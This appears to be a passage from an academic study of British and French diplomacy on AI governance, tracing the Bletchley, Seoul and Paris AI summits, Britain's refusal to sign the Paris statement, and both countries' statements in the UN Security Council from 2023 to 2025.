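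The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official guest list, also includes seven multilateral organisations. It lists the UN and five of the eight forums that Cleverly had named in the Council (UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the ITU and the Global Partnership on AI). The other three forums are meetings rather than organisations. The companies on the list include Palantir and Helsing, which sell AI to armed forces, so Britain had guests who could have discussed AI in war.

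China was the most disputed guest. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, urged him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued in a speech on 26 October that any serious strategy for AI had to include an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Yi Zeng works, were also on the guest list.

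But China was not included when Britain gathered a smaller group on the second day to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, names Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, along with ten AI companies. This group was much closer to the "likeminded allies" Sunak had spoken of in June. Zhang had complained in the Council about exclusive clubs. Britain responded by admitting China to the wider discussion but not to this session, where governments talked to the companies about access to their models.

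Guterres came on the second day and called for a global strategy on AI based on multilateralism. In October he had set up the advisory body he had promised the Council, so he was pursuing his own plan while attending Britain's event. His presence counts against a strong version of the view that the summit and the UN were competing. Evidently the invitation-only format did not keep him away, and Britain did not mind him arguing for the UN there. Sunak's ambition to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation faced more immediate competition from Washington. President Biden had just signed an executive order meant to ensure American leadership on AI, as LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* noted during the summit.

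### The institute and the report

The first of Bletchley's two lasting results was the AI Safety Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models before and after their release. Sunak announced it in his speech of 26 October, and it grew out of a frontier AI taskforce that the government had created earlier in the year. Britain now had staff to do the testing that Clark had recommended to the Council, and they answered to British ministers rather than to any international body.

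Other governments copied the idea. In November 2024 the United States launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose researchers would develop shared tests. A month later Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, presented the network to the Security Council as a source of practical guidance for developers. The network is probably the clearest case of an idea from Bletchley reaching the Council, although an American minister brought it there.

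The second product was the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as its chair and the British institute as its secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, each shortly before a summit. The report assesses evidence and does not recommend policies.

The report resembles two ideas that the Council heard in July 2023: Yi Zeng's working group of experts and Guterres's UN entity modelled partly on the climate panel. Britain responded to neither in the Council, but within four months it had accepted the idea that governments needed shared evidence and was organising an expert review outside the UN.

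Meanwhile, the UN's own plans became more modest. Guterres's advisory body delivered its final report in September 2024 and did not recommend an AI agency for the time being, according to Security Council Report. Its members thought states might need a body with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks grew. They instead proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund, and a network to help poorer countries build expertise. The Global Digital Compact took up the panel and the dialogue that month. A scientific panel overlaps with the Bengio report far more than a body with enforcement powers would have.

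### Seoul, and France's turn as host

The Bletchley Declaration said only that its signatories looked forward to "meeting again in 2024". During the summit, Britain announced that South Korea would co-host a smaller, largely virtual summit within six months, and that France would host the next full summit, in person, about a year after Bletchley. The French summit eventually took place in February 2025.

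France was well qualified to host a summit. It was one of the eleven participants in the second-day session on testing, and Mistral, a French company, was the only firm there from the European Union. The other firms were American, apart from the British-based Google DeepMind. A French summit would also show that the series did not belong to Britain. These reasons suggest why the choice made sense, but they are not a documented account of how the two governments reached it.

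France's position at Bletchley and Seoul shows most clearly in the texts it joined. At Bletchley it signed the Declaration, which emphasised frontier risks, and took part in the session on testing. At the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, which Britain co-hosted, it was one of eleven signatories to the leaders' declaration. The same eleven had made up the small group at Bletchley, so China was again excluded. South Korea's ambassador, Hwang, later summarised the themes of the Seoul declaration for the Security Council as safety, innovation and inclusivity. Safety, which had given the Bletchley summit its name, was therefore one of three themes by the time France took over as host.

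In September 2024 South Korea hosted another summit in Seoul, the second REAIM meeting on military AI. Britain had helped to organise the civil AI summit there earlier that year, and according to Hwang's account in the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), it co-hosted this one too, with the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. Participants adopted a "blueprint for action" on the responsible use of AI by armed forces.

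This complicates the separate-tracks reading. Military AI did have its own track, but the Security Council was not the main part of it. British ministers, who had kept war out of Bletchley, could take it to REAIM and, from October 2024, to the General Assembly, where South Korea and the Netherlands introduced a draft resolution on military AI. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Every member of the Security Council voted for it except Russia, which voted against.

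### Britain on disinformation, December 2023

On 19 December 2023, seven weeks after the Bletchley summit, two elected Council members, Albania and the United Arab Emirates, held an Arria-formula meeting on AI and its effect on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. The meeting was open to all UN members. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), the organisers wanted to build on Britain's July briefing and on resolution 2686, a text on tolerance and peace that Britain and the Emirates had written together and the Council had adopted that June.

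The hosts asked the Council's members which tools the Council should use to assess AI's power to disrupt, both in general and in particular countries. Mungo Woodifield, a spokesperson for the British mission, did not answer the question. In *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, he recalled the July meeting, welcomed "further discussion" and supported a code of conduct on online information that the UN Secretariat was preparing. He warned that AI made it easier, quicker and cheaper to spread falsehoods in hundreds of languages, with billions of people due to vote in the coming year. He then restated the four principles, including the one on democracy that was missing from the Bletchley text.

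Woodifield also cited the summit, saying that states at Bletchley had recognised an urgent need to address AI's ability to "manipulate or generate deceptive content". This was accurate, but he gave the point more weight than it has in the Declaration, where it gets one sentence after a long list of other concerns. His closing appeal for "human-centric, trustworthy, and responsible AI" that "supports the good of all" also comes almost word for word from the Declaration. Britain was using a meeting of Council members to spread the language of its summit, and the statement is better evidence for the support reading than anything in the concept note.

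There is no verbatim record of the meeting, and France does not appear to have published a statement from it. In July, de Rivière had treated disinformation as the most serious danger of generative AI, so France already had a position on the subject.

### Two presidencies without AI

Britain and France each chaired the Council once in 2024, France in January and Britain in November, but neither used its month for a meeting on AI. Security Council Report's list of past Council meetings on technology has no entry for either month. France had a summit to prepare for, and Britain had introduced the subject in the Council only sixteen months before its November turn. Either month would have been convenient for such a meeting if the government in the chair had seen the Council as a regular partner of the summits.

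Switzerland, an elected member, did more with the subject. On 21 October 2024 it held a briefing on how scientific developments could affect peace and security, and it drafted a presidential statement in which the Council undertook to consider scientific advances more systematically. All members, including Russia, agreed to it. The statement is general, but it shows that the permanent members could agree on a text in this area despite their divisions.

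Woodward supported the Swiss approach. In *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves as a force for peace*, she told the Council that it "must remain ahead of emerging threats". She named neurotechnology, engineering biology and AI, and was concerned about how their dangers might compound where the technologies converged. Her concerns were close to the frontier risks in her 2023 note, but she now treated AI as one technology among several.

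### The American meeting of December 2024

The United States held the Council's next formal meeting on AI, a briefing like Britain's in 2023, on 19 December 2024, with Blinken in the chair. In Britain, Labour under Keir Starmer had replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July. Kariuki, who had described the plans for the first meeting to PassBlue, gave the British statement.

Kariuki reminded the Council that Britain had convened that first meeting. He said governments had since made significant progress in working together, and named the Global Digital Compact and the "United Kingdom-initiated" AI summits. He did not say what the summits had done, or mention Bletchley, Seoul or the Paris summit, which was less than eight weeks away. He also left out the AI Safety Institute and the Bengio report, the two most useful things Britain could have shown the Council.

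Britain also gave the dangers of AI less emphasis than before. Kariuki acknowledged that AI could escalate conflicts and cause harm, and referred to risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation or loss of control. The UK government published the speech as *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, a title that fairly reflects its emphasis. Hwang warned the Council that threats could come "from AI being out of human control", the concern that Britain had made prominent at Bletchley.

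Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the briefers invited by the United States, told the Council that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He expected machines to match and surpass human abilities eventually, perhaps in a decade or two, but to remain under human control. He asked governments not to hinder open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Britain and the other Bletchley signatories had written of potential catastrophe from models already at the frontier. Kariuki called the briefings insightful and did not address the disagreement.

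On military AI, Kariuki welcomed an American-led declaration on responsible military use, REAIM and the draft resolution in the General Assembly, all of them outside the Council. He offered the UN's own peace work smaller and more practical help. At the request of the Department of Peace Operations, Britain was writing a paper on how peacekeepers could use AI to collect data and make decisions. It was also contributing £58 million for research on responsible AI in six African countries. He did not ask the Council itself to do anything. His last sentence repeated the end of Cleverly's 2023 speech, about seizing opportunities and grasping challenges "decisively and optimistically", but left out Cleverly's call for global unity on essential principles.

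Jay Dharmadhikari spoke for France and said much more about his own country's summit. He told the Council that the AI Action Summit would take place on 10 and 11 February 2025 and that a primary goal was to help create "a common framework for AI governance". He listed the expected participants and two of the subjects, AI's environmental impact and market concentration. He did not mention Bletchley or Seoul, so neither Britain nor France named the earlier summits to the Council.

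He also linked the Paris summit to the Council's work on peace and security. He said that generative AI was aiding disinformation campaigns meant to destabilise societies and states, and that AI was helping attackers find weaknesses in computer systems. The summit, he said, would be a chance to identify "concrete solutions". Cleverly had made a similar link in July 2023, when he described threats to peace to the Council and then announced a summit at which governments would act. Dharmadhikari kept to France's older position on autonomous weapons, however, and supported the talks in Geneva. He added that France had co-sponsored the draft resolution on military AI.

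Unlike Kariuki, he suggested something for the Council to do. Its members should continue to consider AI in their work, for example when discussing peacekeeping operations or monitoring sanctions. The proposal was modest, and Britain had made nearly the same one in Woodward's concept note seventeen months earlier. Both countries had also spoken about peacekeeping and military AI, which the Bletchley Declaration had left out. Both pointed to other forums for military AI, so the Council's own task, if it had one, was to improve the UN's missions rather than to govern AI.

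Blinken went further, saying that the Council's members should use their collective power to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Britain and France neither supported nor opposed this. Vasily Nebenzia of Russia rejected the Council as a venue, as Polyanskiy had in 2023. His new argument was that leaders at the UN's Summit of the Future had outlined the UN's arrangements for AI that September without including the Security Council. He supported the UN's coordinating role as a "counterweight to the various non-inclusive formats with politicized agendas". He did not name the AI summits, but Russia had not been at Bletchley, and the next speaker, Dharmadhikari, announced another summit by invitation. Fu Cong of China also objected to "small cliques" and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, although China had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

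### The Global Digital Compact

Guterres had asked the Council's members that morning to move quickly on the Compact's scientific panel and global dialogue. Britain and France had accepted both in September, when UN members adopted the Compact by consensus. In the Council, the two countries spoke well of the Compact but did not mention the panel or the dialogue.

Kariuki cited the Compact as evidence of progress in the same sentence as the summits, as though they were part of one effort. Dharmadhikari went further, saying that the Compact had focused on France's own concerns: governance that includes all states, access to AI for poorer countries, and the danger of rival sets of rules. He said France would host the Paris summit "with those objectives in mind". By his account, the summit would serve aims that the whole UN membership had agreed.

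Guterres had just described the Compact as the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance, yet France was proposing to work on a common framework at a meeting to which it chose the guests. Dharmadhikari did not explain how the two would fit together. By contrast, Ecuador's foreign minister called the UN dialogue a fundamental step, and Fu asked states to implement the Compact so that developing countries could benefit from AI. Britain and France had reason to be less eager, because they already had places in the summits' inner group and Britain provided the secretariat for the expert report that a UN panel would partly duplicate. By the end of 2024 neither had used the Council to press for the new UN bodies, though their silence does not show that they opposed them.

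## The Paris summit of February 2025 and Britain's refusal to sign

The AI Action Summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, less than eight weeks after Dharmadhikari had announced it to the Security Council. It ended the next day with a joint statement that about sixty governments signed, including China's. Britain, which had started the series of summits, refused to sign, as did the United States.

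### A broader summit

President Emmanuel Macron co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. The summit drew participants from more than 100 countries, according to its final statement, whereas Britain had planned the Bletchley summit for about 100 guests.

France also changed the summit's focus. In the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) interpret the change from "Safety" to "Action" in the name as a sign that the organisers wanted to get beyond the catastrophic risks of the most advanced systems. The organisers asked how to spread AI widely and fairly, protect freedoms, and make the technology serve the public interest. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they promised to show fifty public-interest projects and to demystify AI, "in a shift from science fiction to reality".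 More than 700 people and organisations had taken part in their five working groups.

Energy was a new subject for the summits. Climate Action reported that Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, announced an observatory to collect data on how much electricity AI needs. The signatories also planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

Safety stayed on the programme but was no longer central. Bengio had just finished the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, but the organisers did not invite him to present it in the official programme, so he discussed it at side events. Companies that had promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks for their most powerful models had no clear opportunity to report on their progress. Britain had a stake in both the report and the promises, since it provided the report's secretariat and had co-hosted the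 Seoul summit.

Many people who had been enthusiastic about Bletchley were dismayed. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged governments not to sign the statement. By contrast, Bruun and her colleagues report that critics of Bletchley's narrow focus welcomed the chance to discuss energy use, bias, and the poor performance of AI outside the English-speaking world.

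### Current AI

The summit also produced Current AI, a partnership to support AI in the public interest. Governments, philanthropies and technology companies launched it together, according to a French presidential announcement linked in SCAI's *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. It appears in the summit's statement as a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" with nine founding countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. France was the only permanent Security Council member among them.

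Current AI's founders wanted to bring together scattered public and private projects, and to help countries with data, models, computing power, audits, training and finance. They aimed to raise $2.5 billion. It is not clear how much they have raised since, so the target is better evidence of France's ambitions than of what Current AI can afford.

The plan suited the General Assembly's agenda better than the Security Council's. Poorer countries had asked for help building their own AI capacity, and the Global Digital Compact had promised it.

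### The working group on governance

One of the five working groups dealt with international governance. Abhishek Singh, an official in India's technology ministry, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, chaired it. Its members were 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, and they met over seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, says the group aimed to find points of consensus, map the field and produce material for further work, "notably within the UN".

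The members agreed early on that governance need not mean regulation. It could also include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, open standards and the exchange of good practice. They found that five familiar principles covered most of the issues:

- inclusive growth and sustainable development
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
- transparency
- robustness, security and safety
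- accountability

They added newer concerns, such as the survival of smaller languages and cultures, market structure, and who gets access to the technology. They also considered skills and public infrastructure just as important as written commitments.

The group was less successful on the questions that divide governments. Its chairs, Singh and Verdier, described its discussions of how to make countries' standards and policies compatible as important "albeit inconclusive". The group also reached no conclusion on how to reconcile international law with national or regional preferences. The chairs thought the variety of issues called for a designed system of AI governance, but admitted that the group had not properly debated this.

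They recommended that governments agree on what needs governing before designing the institutions. They did not propose that the UN should run such a system. The group compiled a review of existing initiatives, using reports from the organisations behind them. Its rapporteurs had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check these reports, so they chose not to publish the review. They shared it with the group's members, the organisations concerned, and the diplomats working out how to implement the Global Digital Compact.

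This fell short of the common framework that France had told the Security Council in December it hoped to help create. The group's review, which it called the AI Governance Framework, was an unverified and unpublished inventory of what others were doing. France had offered its work to the UN, as Dharmadhikari had implied it would, but the offer went to the people setting up the Assembly's scientific panel and dialogue. The chairs did not mention the Security Council.

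### What the signatories offered the UN

In the statement's firmest passage on the UN, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start the scientific panel and the global dialogue. They set no date and did not explain how future summits would relate to either body. Their general priority on the subject, "reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance", does not explain that relationship either.

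The negotiators changed this part of the text in the last few days. In the draft of 7 February, the AI Action Summit's participants stated that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which was the working group's job. In the final version, they only took note of discussions in various international forums. The negotiators also added a footnote tying the call for inclusive dialogue to the World Summit on the Information Society, a long-running UN process. The final text therefore contains one more reference to the UN than the draft and less about what the summit itself had achieved. Nobody explained the changes publicly.

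In *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, delivered on 11 February, Guterres described the UN as "an inclusive, transparent and effective platform for AI solidarity". He urged everyone to support creating the scientific panel "without delay" and said the dialogue would take place within the UN so that all countries had a voice. He said the UN would complement the work of the OECD, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and he was confident that the discussions in Paris would enrich the dialogue.

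Most of the speech was about inequality. Guterres said that power over AI sat "in the hands of a few", that most developing countries were being left behind, and that the world must not divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots". He praised Current AI as an important contribution and called for systems that use less energy. He kept to the summit's civil agenda and the UN bodies that dealt with it. He did not mention weapons, war or the Security Council, although in July 2023 he had asked the Council to support a ban on some autonomous weapons by 2026.

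France gave the UN Secretary-General a prominent place at the Paris summit, and he used it to promote the General Assembly's new bodies. The AI Action Summit's English list of signatories also includes the UN and UNESCO. The summit therefore hardly seems a rival to those bodies. It could still have become one if its signatories had left them unfunded or carried on the same work elsewhere, but there was no sign of that in February 2025.

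The passage on safety is short. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks to "information integrity", meaning mostly disinformation. They did not mention the Bengio report or the safety institutes, or repeat the Bletchley warnings about cyberattacks, biological risks, loss of control and catastrophic harm. Safety also appears in a list of topics for "global reflection", beside gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

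### Who signed

On the day, the French presidency issued two slightly different lists of signatories. The English list numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so it has 57, followed by 15 organisations. The French list, attached to the Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia. Its 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, account for the figure of 60 signatories in many news reports.

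The number of signatories grew from 58 on 11 February. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) had already reported that the French presidency thought more countries might sign. Climate Action counted 61 countries, and Bruun and her colleagues later gave the best figure for the final total, 62 states plus the European Union and the African Union.

China signed in Paris. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China had not signed the Seoul declaration. France therefore brought it back into the series. France did not invite Russia. The first list of signatories included seven African countries, up from three at Bletchley. Ghana, which had objected in the Security Council to small groups making the rules, was still missing. Six of the Council's fifteen members at the time were on the list: China, Denmark, France,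 Greece, Slovenia and South Korea.

Four of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France and the United States) had signed at Bletchley, and their agreement had been one of Britain's main achievements in 2023. Only China and France signed in Paris.

### Britain's explanation

Britain gave little explanation at first. On 11 February, a spokesperson for Starmer told Reuters that discussions were continuing and that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". By late afternoon the prime minister's office was more specific. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), the office said the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security".

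The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes the British government's fullest explanation for not signing. The government said it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but thought the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". It added that it had signed other agreements at the summit, including on sustainability and cybersecurity.

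Britain gave the same reasons five months later. Lord Effingham had asked about the refusal in the House of Lords, and Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, answered in a letter on 24 July. She repeated the February wording almost exactly, and added that Britain still intended to legislate on AI and that its law must fit within "a broader global approach to AI security". She said the government looked forward to further discussions on security, but did not say where they should take place.

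The complaint about governance had some merit. The signatories had endorsed two UN bodies that did not yet exist and noted the efforts of several that did, without assigning tasks to any of them. But the government never explained what it meant by practical clarity. It might have wanted firmer arrangements, perhaps with a larger role for the safety institutes. It might instead have disliked the text's support for a UN role, but this is less likely because Britain had accepted the panel and the dialogue when it joined the Compact.

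Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". The government had objected only to what the statement left out. Governments often sign incomplete declarations, especially non-binding ones, and Britain had signed one at Bletchley that mentioned no existing forum for AI except the summits.

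### Was London following Washington?

The obvious alternative explanation is that Britain refused because the United States did. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency three weeks earlier, and his vice-president, JD Vance, came to Paris to argue against heavy regulation. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that he criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against cooperation with China. According to DW, he argued that partnering with cheap options like those China was offering meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He is unlikely to have liked a statement that China had signed and that named China's World AI Conference among the next venues for following up on its commitments.

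Several things support this explanation. The two refusals came on the same day. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentions reports that Washington had questioned the wording, which reportedly referred to "sustainable and inclusive AI". The British government gave a vague reason first and detailed ones later, as it might have done if it had made the decision before working out how to explain it. Some commentators cited by Bruun and her colleagues also interpreted the refusal as a diplomatic manoeuvre prompted by the new American approach, and as a sign that Britain disliked the summit's change of theme.

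*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the British and American refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". This explanation is unconvincing for Britain, because its government signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit and mentioned it when defending its refusal.

Starmer's spokesman denied that Britain had refused because of the United States: "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest". His denial is weak evidence, since he would have said the same if it had been untrue. The difference between the two governments' positions is stronger evidence. The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, wrote that they had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain found the text too vague on governance and too weak on security, while the Trump administration, which did not explain its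 decision at the time, generally wanted less international regulation of AI.

People with no reason to follow Washington shared Britain's low opinion of the text, so the government's dissatisfaction could have been real. The safety campaigners had called the text vague and unambitious before Britain refused to sign it. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management".

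The two explanations are compatible. There is no public evidence that Washington asked Britain to refuse, and the stated reasons match Britain's longer record on AI. But those reasons do not fully explain why a government that agreed with "much of" a non-binding text would embarrass a close ally over the rest. The American refusal probably made Britain's easier. If the United States had signed, Britain would have been the only Bletchley host or co-host, and the only leading Western AI power, outside the agreement. By refusing alongside Washington, Britain avoided both isolation and an early disagreement with a new administration. This is an inference from the circumstances, and the drafts and messages that the governments exchanged could still contradict it.

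### National security in a civil text

Britain had raised national security at the Security Council in July 2023, so it makes sense that it would complain when a summit text omitted the subject. The word "security" does not occur in the English version of the Paris statement.

Because the text covered only civil AI, its signatories could not have dealt properly with AI in war. If the government meant this by "harder questions", it was asking the summit to do something the series had never done, even when Britain ran it.

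But this restriction explains only part of the gap. The Bletchley declaration also did not mention war, yet its signatories expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the Paris signatories could have done the same. Britain had good reason to think the Paris statement was weaker than the Bletchley one on these dangers.

The government's case would look stronger if it had pressed these points at the Security Council, but Kariuki mentioned neither subject in his speech there eight weeks before the Paris summit. Neither Starmer's office nor Twycross suggested taking the questions that a civil summit could not answer to the Council. This evidence suggests that Britain had no settled plan to use the summits for civil AI and the Council for security.

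### The declaration on weapons

France addressed military AI during the summit in a separate text, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-Enabled Weapon Systems, which came out on 11 February, the same day as the main statement. The French defence ministry had held an event on military AI the previous afternoon at the École Militaire, the war college in Paris. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, published by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, quotes one of the speakers, who thought the event and the declaration had broken with the summits' practice of avoiding the subject.

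The central commitment is that the signatories will not let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The French government described it this way in *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a paper it submitted for Guterres's 2025 report on military AI. In *Amendement N°AE2*, Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026) quote a second commitment, that humans remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of military AI.

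Because of the word "completely", a signatory could argue that the pledge does not apply to a weapon that a commander switches on, limits to a certain area and period, and leaves to find and attack its own targets. Such a weapon is autonomous by the usual definition, but a human is still in charge of it. France had already taken this position in an earlier submission to the UN on autonomous weapons, in which it supported a prohibition on "fully autonomous" lethal systems and wanted states to use the others in compliance with humanitarian law. The declaration therefore added little to what France had already accepted.

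Saintoul and his colleagues, deputies of the left-wing party La France insoumise, described the declaration as a promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons, which is broader than the words they quoted. In July 2026 French deputies adopted their amendment, which inserted a reference to the declaration in a proposed resolution in favour of a binding treaty. The sponsors also said that the commitment needed to be more precise and to be followed by action.

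At first 26 states signed, most of them European. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* names Bulgaria, Chile, Greece, Italy, Malta and Portugal among them. The French government's 2025 submission counted 28 supporters. This was less than half the number that supported the civil statement. It was also well below the roughly 60 countries that, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, had endorsed the REAIM blueprint in Seoul in 2024.

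France appears to have been the only permanent member that joined the weapons declaration. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Britain and the United States signed neither that declaration nor the main statement. HCSS mentions China as a supporter of the main statement but contrasts this with the narrower, mostly European support for the weapons declaration, which suggests that China did not join it.

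| Permanent member | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement on civil AI, 2025 | Paris declaration on weapons, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Signed | Apparently did not sign |
| France | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Russia | Not at the summit | Not invited to the summit | Not invited to the summit |
| United States | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |

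Britain's absence from the last column is hard to reconcile with its explanation of the refusal. The declaration addressed one of the hardest security questions about AI, which Woodward had described in 2023 as a main concern of the first Council meeting. Britain was also willing to discuss military AI with other governments, and had co-hosted the REAIM summit five months earlier. It may have thought the text badly drafted, or preferred REAIM and the talks in Geneva, but it gave no public reason. It was more cautious than France in Geneva too, where in September 2025 France was among 42 states that declared themselves ready to move towards negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, and Britain was not, according to Bruun and her colleagues' list.

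Guterres mentioned the declaration in his June 2025 report on military AI, which the General Assembly had requested. In its submission for that report, France asked for a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states and run by consensus, and suggested the Assembly's First Committee as a forum. It did not want the process to begin before the Geneva group's mandate ran out in 2026, and it warned against creating too many overlapping discussions. Two months after the summit, France nevertheless helped to organise another discussion of AI, among members of the Security Council.

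## France and Britain in the Council after Paris, April and September 2025

France presided over the Security Council in April 2025, two months after its AI summit. It could have held a formal meeting on AI, but instead it joined Greece and South Korea in organising an informal Arria-formula meeting on "safe, inclusive, trustworthy" AI for international peace and security. Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands co-sponsored it. Greece led the work. Its ambassador chaired the meeting, its diplomats prepared the concept note, and the French speaker welcomed a Greek initiative with which France was "associated".

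The informal format is only weak evidence that AI mattered little to France. The *Petit Manuel* (2025), a guide to the French presidency by France's UN association (AFNU), lists the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Ukraine, Syria, Lebanon and Sudan among the presidency's main priorities. These would have filled much of the month anyway. An Arria-formula meeting also let states outside the Council, such as Italy, speak.

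### The purpose of the April meeting

The organisers asked what the UN, "including the Security Council", could do in practice about the many national, regional and international initiatives on the responsible use of AI. Their many aims ranged from keeping military AI out of the wrong hands to promoting democratic values and economic development.

These initiatives include the AI summits, so two summit hosts, France and South Korea, were asking Council members how to follow up work that governments had done elsewhere. Britain had not mentioned any summit in its 2023 concept note. Judged by its stated purpose, the April meeting fits the support reading better than either of the Council's earlier formal meetings on AI.

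There is no verbatim record of the meeting. The United Nations has published an automatic transcript, but it has no official standing, garbles several names and gives the interpreters' English for those who spoke in other languages.

One of the three briefers, Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, described the Paris summit as the successor to Bletchley and Seoul. She presented the declaration on human control of weapons as one of its key outcomes. This made the summit look more relevant to the Council than its main statement did, since that statement covers only civil AI. She also suggested that the Council hold an annual session to assess AI technology and its implications for peace and security. This was the most specific idea for a continuing Council role that members had heard since Yi Zeng suggested a working group in 2023.

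In April 2025 Charlotte Scaddan, the UN's senior adviser on information integrity, said that people had used AI-generated images, audio and video as weapons in conflicts "from Ukraine to Gaza to Sudan", and that false stories about peacekeepers and aid workers were putting them in danger. Britain had offered the Council hardly any evidence of present harm from AI in July 2023.

### France's three messages

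France's deputy ambassador said that the Council must study AI in greater detail, within its mandate, and then gave three messages.

The first was about governance in general. The deputy ambassador said AI was developing at different speeds around the world and might end up serving only a privileged few, so governments had a duty to agree on a shared framework. The deputy ambassador said this ambition had been "at the heart" of the Paris summit and presented the summit as a model for pursuing it, citing the participation of more than 100 countries and "inclusive discussions" between governments, researchers, companies and civil society. The deputy ambassador's example was Current AI, which was to reach its fundraising target over five years.

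France had told the Council in December that the summit would help create such a framework, and in April it was still calling for one. The deputy ambassador did not mention that the working group on governance had left the main disagreements unresolved, or that Britain and the United States had refused to sign the summit's statement.

The second message was that AI must respect international law. On this point, the deputy ambassador called for the UN to set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue quickly, and supported Spain and Costa Rica, which were leading the negotiations on them. The deputy ambassador said the Security Council's work would "undoubtedly benefit" from both. France had not mentioned either body in the Council in December. The statement suggests that France thought the panel and the dialogue should produce a common understanding of AI for the Council to draw on.

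The deputy ambassador discussed military AI under the same heading, citing the Paris declaration on weapons, which 27 states had supported by then. France also supported REAIM, the General Assembly's resolution on military AI and the Geneva bodies that deal with autonomous weapons. It did not ask the Security Council to take over any of this work.

In its third message, France said the Council had to respond to the threat of people using AI to spread disinformation that harmed peacekeeping missions or made them look illegitimate. It said the Council and its subsidiary bodies, which include the committees that oversee sanctions, should also make better use of AI to monitor embargoes and help peacekeepers carry out their mandates.

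Greece's ambassador asked for more, suggesting that the Council consider putting provisions on the responsible use of AI into the mandates of all peace operations. Slovenia noted that the Council had already told some of its committees to review certain technological threats periodically, and thought the Council as a whole could do the same. France had helped to convene the meeting, but its request hardly went beyond what Dharmadhikari had suggested in December.

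### Britain does not mention Paris

Britain's representative thanked the organisers for choosing an "inclusive" format and recalled that Britain had convened the first Council meeting on AI in 2023. He then listed British work in four areas:

- Peacekeeping: Britain was still writing the paper on AI that the UN's Department of Peace Operations had requested.
- Safety: it was proud of its part in commissioning the International AI Safety Report.
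- Military AI: it had taken part in REAIM and in the American-led declaration on responsible military use.
- Hate speech: it had supported a new method of monitoring social media, developed with the UN's office on the prevention of genocide.

The representative also said that cybersecurity must be "a core requirement" for any AI system throughout its life. Kariuki had not mentioned cyberattacks in his December speech. The cybersecurity remark was the closest the representative came to the "harder questions around national security" that Britain had found missing from the Paris statement. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

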